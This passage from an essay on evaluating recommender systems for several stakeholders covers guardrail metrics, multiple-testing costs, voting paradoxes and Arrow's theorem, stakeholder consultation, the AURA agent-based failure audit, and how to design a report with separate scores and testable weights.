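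This is close to Munda and Nardo's method, except that the expert doesn't have to find a point of exact indifference. The model can still be wrong about cases the expert hasn't judged. With a fairness weight of 0.4, a system that scored 0.15 on fairness and 1.00 on the other two measures would get 0.66, just ahead of B's 0.65. If the expert considers that fairness score unacceptable, the model can't represent that view, because a weighted sum doesn't set a minimum for any individual score. The evaluator would need a different kind of model and some examples of very unfair systems.

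The choice of experts also affects the weights. If nine judges represent listeners and one represents artists, a model trained on all their answers will mostly reflect the listeners' priorities. Evaluators should fit a separate model to each group's answers before combining them, because a single model would hide disagreement between the groups.

### Guardrail metrics at Spotify

A guardrail metric applies a threshold to changes in a live product. A change must not make the metric worse by more than a set margin, whatever it improves elsewhere. *A dirty dozen* (Dmitriev et al., 2017) gives page load time as an example from Bing and the news site MSN. Faster loading doesn't show that a new feature works, but Microsoft doesn't want the feature to slow its pages down much.

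Schultzberg and colleagues describe the rule that Spotify uses to recommend whether to launch a change. It has four conditions:

1. At least one success metric improves significantly.
2. Every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test, which means that the data rule out a loss larger than the margin.
3. No success, guardrail or other monitored metric gets significantly worse.
4. No quality test finds a problem with the experiment itself, such as the wrong split of users between the two groups.

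In one example, a team wants people to play more minutes of music. Podcast minutes are a guardrail metric, because extra music listening might replace podcasts. The team also monitors other metrics, including the share of users who experience a crash.

The second condition requires evidence that any loss on a guardrail metric is small. The third requires only that the test find no significant harm to a monitored metric, and a small experiment can easily miss a real loss. Schultzberg and colleagues accept this weaker standard because it doesn't require choosing a margin for each monitored metric. If the streaming service monitored little-known artists' exposure instead of making it a guardrail, a launch would be weak evidence that those artists were unharmed.

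Guardrails also favour whichever system is already in use. Suppose the service treats every dimension it isn't trying to improve as a guardrail, with a margin of 0.05. It can't switch from B to A, because provider fairness would fall by 0.45, or from A to B, because relevance would fall by 0.25 and revenue by 0.20. It could still switch from C to B, since every score would improve.

The margin is another trade-off, because it sets how much loss the company will accept for a gain elsewhere. Small losses can add up over many launches. If 20 changes each reduced little-known artists' exposure by 0.9%, each would be within a 1% margin, but together they would cut exposure by 17%. Spotify's third condition helps, since a large enough experiment would show that even a loss within the margin was statistically significant.

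### The statistical cost of many metrics

Each guardrail can block a good change by chance. Companies often design a test to have 80% power, which for a guardrail means that a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing. If five guardrails are independent, the chance of passing all of them is

0.8⁵ = 0.328

So two-thirds of harmless changes would fail. With ten guardrails, only 11% would pass.

The problem is smaller when metrics are correlated. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated experiments with five success metrics and five guardrails, repeating each setup 100,000 times. When the guardrails were independent, harmless changes passed all five of them 33% of the time, as the formula predicts. When every pair of metrics had a correlation of 0.99, they passed 77% of the time. The correlations in most real sets of metrics are probably somewhere in between.

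Testing many metrics also produces false alarms, just as testing many groups of users does. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. In the simulation, Spotify's third condition required ten tests for harm to the success and guardrail metrics. When a change had no effect on any metric, at least one of these tests gave a false alarm 40% of the time.

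The right correction depends on whether a metric is a success metric or a guardrail. Each added success metric gives a useless change another chance to look good, so Schultzberg and colleagues divide the 5% significance level by the number of success metrics. With five, each is tested at 1%. Guardrails don't need this correction, because a change has to pass all of them, so adding one can only make a launch harder. Their tests need more power instead. In the simulation, each guardrail test needed a power of about 97.4% for at least 80% of good changes to launch. Good changes then passed all five independent guardrails 87% of the time, and the complete rule approved 86% of them, up from 26% without any corrections.

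By the standard formula for comparing two averages, raising power from 80% to 97.4% takes about twice as many users. The company could instead keep the same number of users and make the margin 44% wider, but then it would accept larger losses. Schultzberg and colleagues say that experimenters often leave metrics out of the guardrails because of the sample size those metrics would need. If people still consider those metrics informally, the company no longer knows how often it makes the wrong decision.

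Adding five guardrails for artists would therefore protect them from some harmful changes, but it would also block more harmless ones, including changes meant to help artists, unless the service ran larger experiments.

### Dimensions as voters

Another way to avoid weights is to take a majority vote, counting each dimension's ranking as one vote. Relevance and revenue rank the systems A, B, C, and provider fairness ranks them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by two votes to one, so A wins. The vote ignores how much the scores differ, so A would win by the same margin whether its fairness score were 0.64 or 0.

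A majority vote may also have no winner. Here are three invented systems.

| System | Relevance | Provider fairness | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Z2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Z3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

- Z1 beats Z2 on relevance and revenue.
- Z2 beats Z3 on relevance and provider fairness.
- Z3 beats Z1 on provider fairness and revenue.

This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician who described the problem in 1785. An evaluator who compares two systems and then compares the winner with the third will always end up with one system, but which one depends on the order. Z3 wins if the evaluator starts with Z1 and Z2, Z1 wins if they start with Z2 and Z3, and Z2 wins if they start with Z1 and Z3.

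*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example from tests of older language models on formal logic. It treats accuracy, response time and output length as the three voters, with shorter times and outputs counting as better.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

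GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, which makes a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues searched 57 subjects and found cycles in 51 of them. But the benchmark covers 23 models, which form 1,771 groups of three, so there are many chances to find a cycle. If three systems were ranked at random on each of three dimensions, only 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) would produce one. A company also needs only one winner, so a cycle among weaker systems does not matter if another system beats them all.

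A more common problem is deciding whether each metric or each stakeholder gets a vote. If each metric had one vote, and the service measured listeners' outcomes with hit rate and NDCG but artists' outcomes only with exposure, listeners would win whenever their two metrics agreed. The number of metrics would act as a hidden weight, much like the five correlated fairness tests in EvalRS. Giving each stakeholder one vote would avoid this, but somebody would first have to combine each stakeholder's metrics into a ranking.

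Forster and colleagues propose such a vote, in which separate programs would rank job matches from the viewpoints of the candidate, the company and the regulator, and a voting rule would combine the rankings. The result can depend on the rule. Methods based on majority comparisons favour the matches that most programs rank above the alternatives, while methods that add up ranks tend to give niche objectives more influence. Forster and colleagues want developers to compare several rules and document their choice.

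### What Arrow's theorem implies

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. The theorem applies when at least two voters rank at least three options. For a recommender evaluation, Gordienko and colleagues' version of the conditions amounts to this:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is a complete ranking without cycles.
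- **Weak Pareto:** if every dimension ranks one system above another, so does the result.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of two systems in the result depends only on how each dimension orders those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single dimension always decides the result.

No rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting fails social ordering because it can produce cycles. A strict priority order fails non-dictatorship because the first dimension decides every comparison unless the systems tie on it.

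Adding up ranks fails independence because a losing system can change the winner, as J and K did in the comparison of G and H. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until they added Llama 2, a less accurate model that was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus then fell from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

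An evaluation can still avoid the problem that Arrow's theorem identifies. Gordienko and colleagues argue that universal domain is an unrealistic demand, because metrics tend to be related in regular ways. They studied several patterns that prevent cycles, including single-peakedness, in which evaluators can place the systems in a line so that the scores on each dimension peak at one system and fall with distance from it on either side. A, B and C fit this pattern in that order. A scores highest on relevance and revenue, while B scores highest on fairness, with lower scores on either side.

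With three systems and no ties, the rankings are single-peaked exactly when at least one system never comes last. B meets this condition, but Z1, Z2 and Z3 each come last on one dimension. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and the pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 (41%). They used language-model benchmarks, so the share may differ for recommenders.

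The theorem also assumes that voters give only rankings. As *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes, the independence condition excludes information about how large the differences are. A recommender's scores contain this information, and a weighted sum uses it. With scores of 0.90, 0.20 and 0.90, A would have a mean of 0.667 and beat B. With scores of 0.66, 0.20 and 0.66, its mean would be 0.507 and it would lose, although each dimension would rank the two systems in the same order as before. Arrow's independence condition rules out this reversal, but many people would consider it sensible.

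A weighted sum on fixed scales always gives a complete ranking without cycles, respects dominance, and compares two systems without reference to a third, so Arrow's theorem is not an argument against it. But a weighted sum uses the sizes of the differences between scores, so evaluators must decide how a unit of relevance compares with a unit of exposure or revenue. Evaluators who turn to voting usually hope to avoid that judgement.

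## Designing a report with separate scores

Reporting every score separately also requires that judgement, because someone has to decide which stakeholders to include and how many metrics each gets. If the streaming service reports only relevance and revenue, A beats B on both. Provider fairness then has a weight of zero, whether or not anyone intended it.

Such omissions are common. Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023), in *The Many Faces of Fairness*, note that machine-learning research often considers fairness for only one protected group. According to *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), papers typically measure one kind of fairness without comparing it with other metrics. Aird, S̆tefancová and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness*, argue that narrow definitions make it harder to adapt fairness methods to stakeholders' varied needs in practice.

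### One quality counted three times

Measuring the same quality several times has the opposite effect to leaving it out. An evaluator would be doing this if they reported NDCG, recall and hit rate as three separate dimensions and gave each system its original relevance score on all of them, or if they did the same with three metrics of provider fairness.

| Dimensions reported | Mean of A | Mean of B | A leads on | B leads on |
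|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, revenue | 0.875 | 0.650 | 2 | 0 |
| Relevance, fairness, revenue | 0.650 | 0.650 | 2 | 1 |
| Relevance three times, fairness, revenue | 0.750 | 0.650 | 4 | 1 |
| Relevance, fairness three times, revenue | 0.470 | 0.650 | 2 | 3 |

The systems are the same in every row. With equal weights, splitting one of n dimensions into k copies raises its share of the total weight from 1/n to k / (n + k − 1), here from 33% to 60%. Readers who count wins instead of averaging can make the same mistake. They would see A ahead four to one in the third row and B ahead three to two in the fourth.

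Metrics of the same quality rarely agree perfectly, so a second one can be a useful check. To avoid counting the quality twice, an evaluator can choose one headline metric for each quality and list the others underneath. Correlation alone is not a good reason to group metrics. Relevance and revenue might rise and fall together across every system the service has tested, but they would still matter to different people.

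### Asking stakeholders what to measure

Burke and colleagues require a stakeholder check for every metric. A sample of the people concerned looks at computed results and judges whether the metric represents their goals and distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. For example, the streaming service could show artists their monthly scores for audience building. If an artist gained many fans in May and none in June but got the same score for both months, the metric would fail the check. Burke and colleagues add that this process can show which metrics stakeholders consider most important. They suggest interviewing consumers about their values until new participants stop raising new values or goals.

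They also write that practitioners usually have little freedom to consult widely, even when they think it would help. *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022) describes early work, based on interviews with practitioners, on a guide to choosing among the many existing metrics.

In *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) asked providers to design metrics in four focus groups, with 13 people in total. Six posted art, videos or other content online. The other seven used dating apps, and they count as providers because the apps recommend their profiles to others.

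The content creators mostly wanted more exposure, but the dating-app users often complained about being shown to the wrong people. One user who wanted to meet women kept getting likes from men. Another received a racist message from someone outside their stated preferences. A metric that counts only exposure would record both as gains for the provider. One participant proposed measuring how often the app shows people profiles from categories they would reject.

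Both groups also wanted to know how the recommender worked. Some creators had lost posts or reach without an explanation. An exposure metric can show that fewer people saw a post, but not whether its creator learned why. Smith and colleagues point out that transparency is not about how benefits are distributed, so evaluators may need to report it separately from fairness.

Participants had doubts about their own metrics. One would call a platform fair if average exposure differed by no more than 5% between demographic groups, and another if a profile reached at least 50% to 60% of its intended audience. Some worried that such cutoffs were arbitrary. One feared that developers would stop looking for problems once they met the target. Another warned that a platform could meet a target for a small group by driving that group's members away.

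The providers also disagreed. One artist wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art, while another participant made such art. A single provider score would combine their outcomes, and no metric could give both of them what they wanted. The study was small, and most participants were white women, so other providers may have different concerns.

Consumers may overlook providers unless someone raises the subject. Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, interviewed 30 students at a US university. Very few had thought about fairness to providers, but after a short discussion, many considered it important. A survey that only asked consumers what they valued would probably have missed this. But the discussion may have encouraged people to agree. Several participants also wanted the platform to tell them when fairness affected their recommendations, so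 that they could choose between fair and purely personalised lists.

### What Kiva's employees could agree on

Smith, Buhayh and colleagues interviewed 23 employees of Kiva, the microlending site that Burke used as an example of provider fairness. The employees based their ideas of fairness on consequences, equal opportunity, character or duty, and these ideas sometimes conflicted. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes three later workshops with nine employees, held to find out what Kiva should monitor.

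Each workshop chose three indicators. The most popular were the share of lenders who keep lending and the funding rates of loans that were about to expire or nearly funded. Agreeing on an overall assessment was harder, because nobody could predict how improving one indicator would affect the others. This is some evidence that people can agree on separate scores without agreeing on how to combine them, although it comes from a few small groups at one organisation.

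The employees also raised concerns that funding rates don't capture. They wanted Kiva to portray borrowers with dignity, and worried that a clear photo of a smiling face could give one borrower an unfair advantage over another. They disagreed about how far Kiva should steer lenders towards particular loans, which one employee called "playing God". Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues therefore propose monitoring what information lenders see and how many rely on recommendations, as well as who gets funded. They also suggest asking people whether they think the outcomes are fair, but the employees struggled to say how Kiva could measure this.

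Lender retention belongs under the platform's or the lenders' outcomes, because it can rise while some borrowers still get nothing. Some Kiva employees argued that keeping lenders also helps borrowers, since more loans get funded. But the workshops included no lenders or borrowers, and although Kiva's employees know both groups well, they can't validate a metric on their behalf.

### Why one method isn't enough

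A single kind of test can't measure every dimension in a report, even when the dimensions are well chosen. *Leveraging Multi-Method Evaluation for Multi-Stakeholder Settings* (Bauer and Zangerle, 2019) gives the example of a recommender that plays someone's favourite song five times in a row. Each recommendation is accurate, but the listener probably won't enjoy the repetition. The table summarises the paper's argument, with examples from music streaming.

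| Method | What it can measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Whether withheld songs appear near the top | Whether people enjoy the list |
| User study | How good the recommendations seem | Whether the catalogue had better songs |
| A/B test | Plays, purchases and cancellations | Why people behaved as they did |

Artists need several measures too. The number of different listeners would suit an artist who wants to reach new people, while total plays would suit one who wants existing fans to play more songs. Bauer and Zangerle suggest either running two evaluation methods in parallel and interpreting the results together, or using the results of one to design the next. For example, if an A/B test showed that people were skipping more songs, the service could interview some of them to find out why.

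Their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, but they cite a 2017 contest in which teams tested recommenders offline and then with real users. Many systems that did well offline also did well online, but some did much worse. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite research showing that users' perceptions of a recommender's objectives differ substantially from what it optimises. Using several methods costs more and requires a wider range of skills.

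Researchers discussed the same problem in May 2024 at a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre. In the seminar's report, *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems* (Bauer, Said and Zangerle), Jürgen Ziegler writes that one method is not enough for a complete view of a recommender's quality. Ziegler recommends combining tests on data with user studies, partly because accuracy may correlate only weakly with the quality people perceive. But more methods also produce more results to weigh against each other, and Ziegler considers an overall quality score one of the hardest problems in the field. Another participant, Neil Hurley, warned that researchers' choice of metrics can seem arbitrary.

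### AURA's search for unknown failures

All of these methods depend on someone knowing what to look for. Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky (2026), in *AURA*, describe a system developed at the Walt Disney Company that uses AI agents to find failures nobody has defined in advance. The agents are language models that can look up information about users, items and the platform. The process has five main steps:

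1. A language model examines each session, including what the platform recommended and what the viewer did, and labels it good or bad.
2. Agents sort the bad sessions into categories of failure and merge duplicate categories.
3. For each category that is large enough or concerns safety, an agent studies a random sample of sessions and suggests a cause.
4. Another agent checks these findings against the sampled sessions.
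5. A language model uses information about the recommender's code to propose changes, which engineers can accept or reject.

Kim and colleagues tested AURA on two streaming platforms, one for families and one for a general audience.

| | Family platform | General platform |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions judged | 96,801 | 101,594 |
| Sessions labelled bad | 18,901 (19.5%) | 4,154 (4.1%) |
| Share of bad sessions with the wrong genre | 48.3% | 46.0% |
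| Sessions with age-inappropriate suggestions | 533 | 76 |
| Total cost | $349 | $253 |

(The rates of bad sessions are not comparable, because each platform had its own instructions for the judge.)

The age-inappropriate suggestions show how an average can hide a serious failure. On the general platform, they affected 76 sessions, fewer than one in a thousand. If each of these sessions scored 0 instead of 1 on some measure of quality, the average over all sessions would fall by less than 0.001. AURA rated this category "low" in severity because its ratings depend on how many sessions a failure affects. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that frequency and harm are different, and they keep safety categories in the results however few sessions they affect.

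The evidence that AURA's findings are correct is limited. Three other language models reviewed about 200 of the judge's labels on each platform, and a majority agreed with 96.0% of them on the family platform and 87.6% on the general one. Nobody has yet compared the findings with a separate human audit. Agents in one early run also invented 904 session identifiers, so Kim and colleagues added a program that removes any identifier missing from the original data.

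AURA generated two proposed fixes to reduce genre mismatches on the general platform. Kim and colleagues tested both offline, and neither improved the ranking for the 1,911 affected sessions. AURA's diagnosis may have been wrong, or the fixes may have been inadequate. Testing them offline avoided an A/B test on real viewers.

Kim and colleagues haven't compared AURA with other ways of finding failures, so ordinary subgroup analysis might have found some of the same problems. The published categories also concern only viewers. On the family platform, AURA traced many failures to a preference for globally popular titles. That preference could also hurt little-known providers, but searching viewers' sessions doesn't measure that harm. The streaming service could use a similar system to find problems for listeners, but it would still need other evidence about artists.

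### A one-page report for A and B

The streaming service could put its main results for A and B on one page. The scores below match the earlier examples, and all the other details are invented. The ± values are 95% margins of error, and a system passes only if its whole interval is above the minimum.

| Dimension | Metric | A | B | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer relevance | Mean NDCG | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.65 ± 0.01 | 0.60 | Both pass |
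| Provider fairness | 1 minus the Gini index of artists' exposure | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.65 ± 0.05 | 0.50 | A fails, B passes |
| Platform revenue | Monthly revenue per listener, divided by $10 | 0.85 ± 0.06 | 0.65 ± 0.06 | 0.60 | A passes, B is uncertain |

B's revenue could be as low as 0.59, so the service needs more data before it can say that B meets all three minimums.

The next part of the page covers the people each system serves worst.

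| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG for fans of minority-language music (5% of listeners) | 0.58 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.04 |
| Share of exposure for the 60% of artists with the smallest audiences | 2% | 30% |
| Artists with no exposure | 31% | 3% |

A is much better for the average listener but shows no advantage for fans of minority-language music. The last row shows how many artists get nothing, which the Gini index does not show.

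Below the tables, the evaluator adds what the scores leave out:

- **Known failures:** A often recommends songs that the listener has already skipped. Explicit songs appeared in 3 of 10,000 children's playlists under A and 4 of 10,000 under B.
- **Not measured:** songwriters' royalties and ticket sales at concert venues.
- **Consultation:** 14 artists and 20 listeners checked the metrics before testing began. The artists asked for the count of artists with no exposure.

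The note on consultation follows Burke and colleagues' recommendation that researchers report how they identified and consulted stakeholders and how this led to their choice of metrics. Readers can see from the list of unmeasured outcomes which stakeholders have a weight of zero.

### Testing the weights

If the service also wants an aggregate score, it should print the formula next to it:

(relevance + provider fairness + revenue) / 3

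Both systems have a mean score of 0.65. If the errors in the six scores are independent, the margin of error for the difference between the two means is about 0.04. The aggregate belongs below the minimums in the report, because readers could otherwise take the tie to mean that A is acceptable.

The evaluator can then show how the result depends on the weights. A has the higher weighted sum if

0.25 × relevance weight + 0.20 × revenue weight > 0.45 × fairness weight

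Since the weights add up to 1, the fairness weight nearly settles the result.

| Weight on provider fairness | Higher weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Below 0.308 | A |
| 0.308 to 0.357 | Depends on how relevance and revenue share the rest |
| Above 0.357 | B |

Readers don't need to choose an exact weight to use this table. Someone who thinks fairness should count for about half of the total can see that B ranks first, and someone who would give it a fifth can see that A does. The cutoffs are uncertain because the scores are. The upper cutoff would be 0.338 if A's provider fairness were 0.16, the low end of its interval, and 0.379 if it were 0.24, the high end.

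The percentage of all possible weightings under which each system wins is less neutral than it looks, because it depends on which dimensions the evaluator included, just as the average does. If every combination of weights is equally likely, A wins 55% of the time, but only 36% if the evaluator leaves out revenue.

### Readers who combine the scores anyway

One objection to separate scores is that readers will combine them in their heads. Many will, and some will do it badly, for example by counting how many scores each system wins on.

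But readers with different priorities should be able to reach different conclusions. An artists' union and an investor could each apply their own weights to the scores for A and B, which they couldn't do if they saw only two means of 0.65. Separate scores also help people revise their weights. One Kiva employee suggested starting with a weight for each variable, measuring the results and then adjusting the weights, which requires knowing which outcomes changed.

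The service has to choose one system, so its managers can't leave the weighting to readers. Before they see the results, they could write down how much relevance or revenue they would give up for fairness, then compare their answer with the table of weights. If they choose a system that doesn't match what they wrote, they should have to explain why.

### Choosing only the favourable dimensions

A more serious problem is that authors can report only the dimensions on which their system does well. Suppose two systems are equally good, so that each has an even chance of leading on any of ten independent metrics. The probability that the new system leads on at least three is

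1 − (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 = 0.945

An author who tests all ten metrics could therefore find three favourable ones to report about 95% of the time. If the author had to name three metrics before the test, the probability that all three would be favourable would be 1/8, or 12.5%.

A single score doesn't prevent selective reporting, because an author can still choose which metrics go into it and how much each one counts. Fixing the dimensions in advance helps with both separate scores and a single score. The plan also needs to specify the length of the recommendation lists, the groups, the minimums and the ends of each scale, since these can all change the result. The authors then report every planned result, including the unfavourable ones.

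Fixing the list of dimensions in advance has limits. Developers who already know their system's strengths can choose favourable dimensions from the start, so stakeholders should have a say in the list. Authors can also report every score but mention only the good ones in the headline. A fixed list also can't include a failure that nobody has discovered yet.

Kim and colleagues faced a similar problem with AURA. When the agents could invent their own categories on the general platform, they produced more than 30 overlapping ones. A fixed list of 13 gave much cleaner results, but an initial phase was needed to show which categories to include.

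An evaluator can use one set of data to look for problems and a new set to measure them. If a reviewer of the A and B report finds that both systems keep recommending songs by artists whom listeners have blocked, the service should publish that finding immediately and label it as unplanned. It can then add a metric for blocked artists to the next plan and measure it on new sessions.
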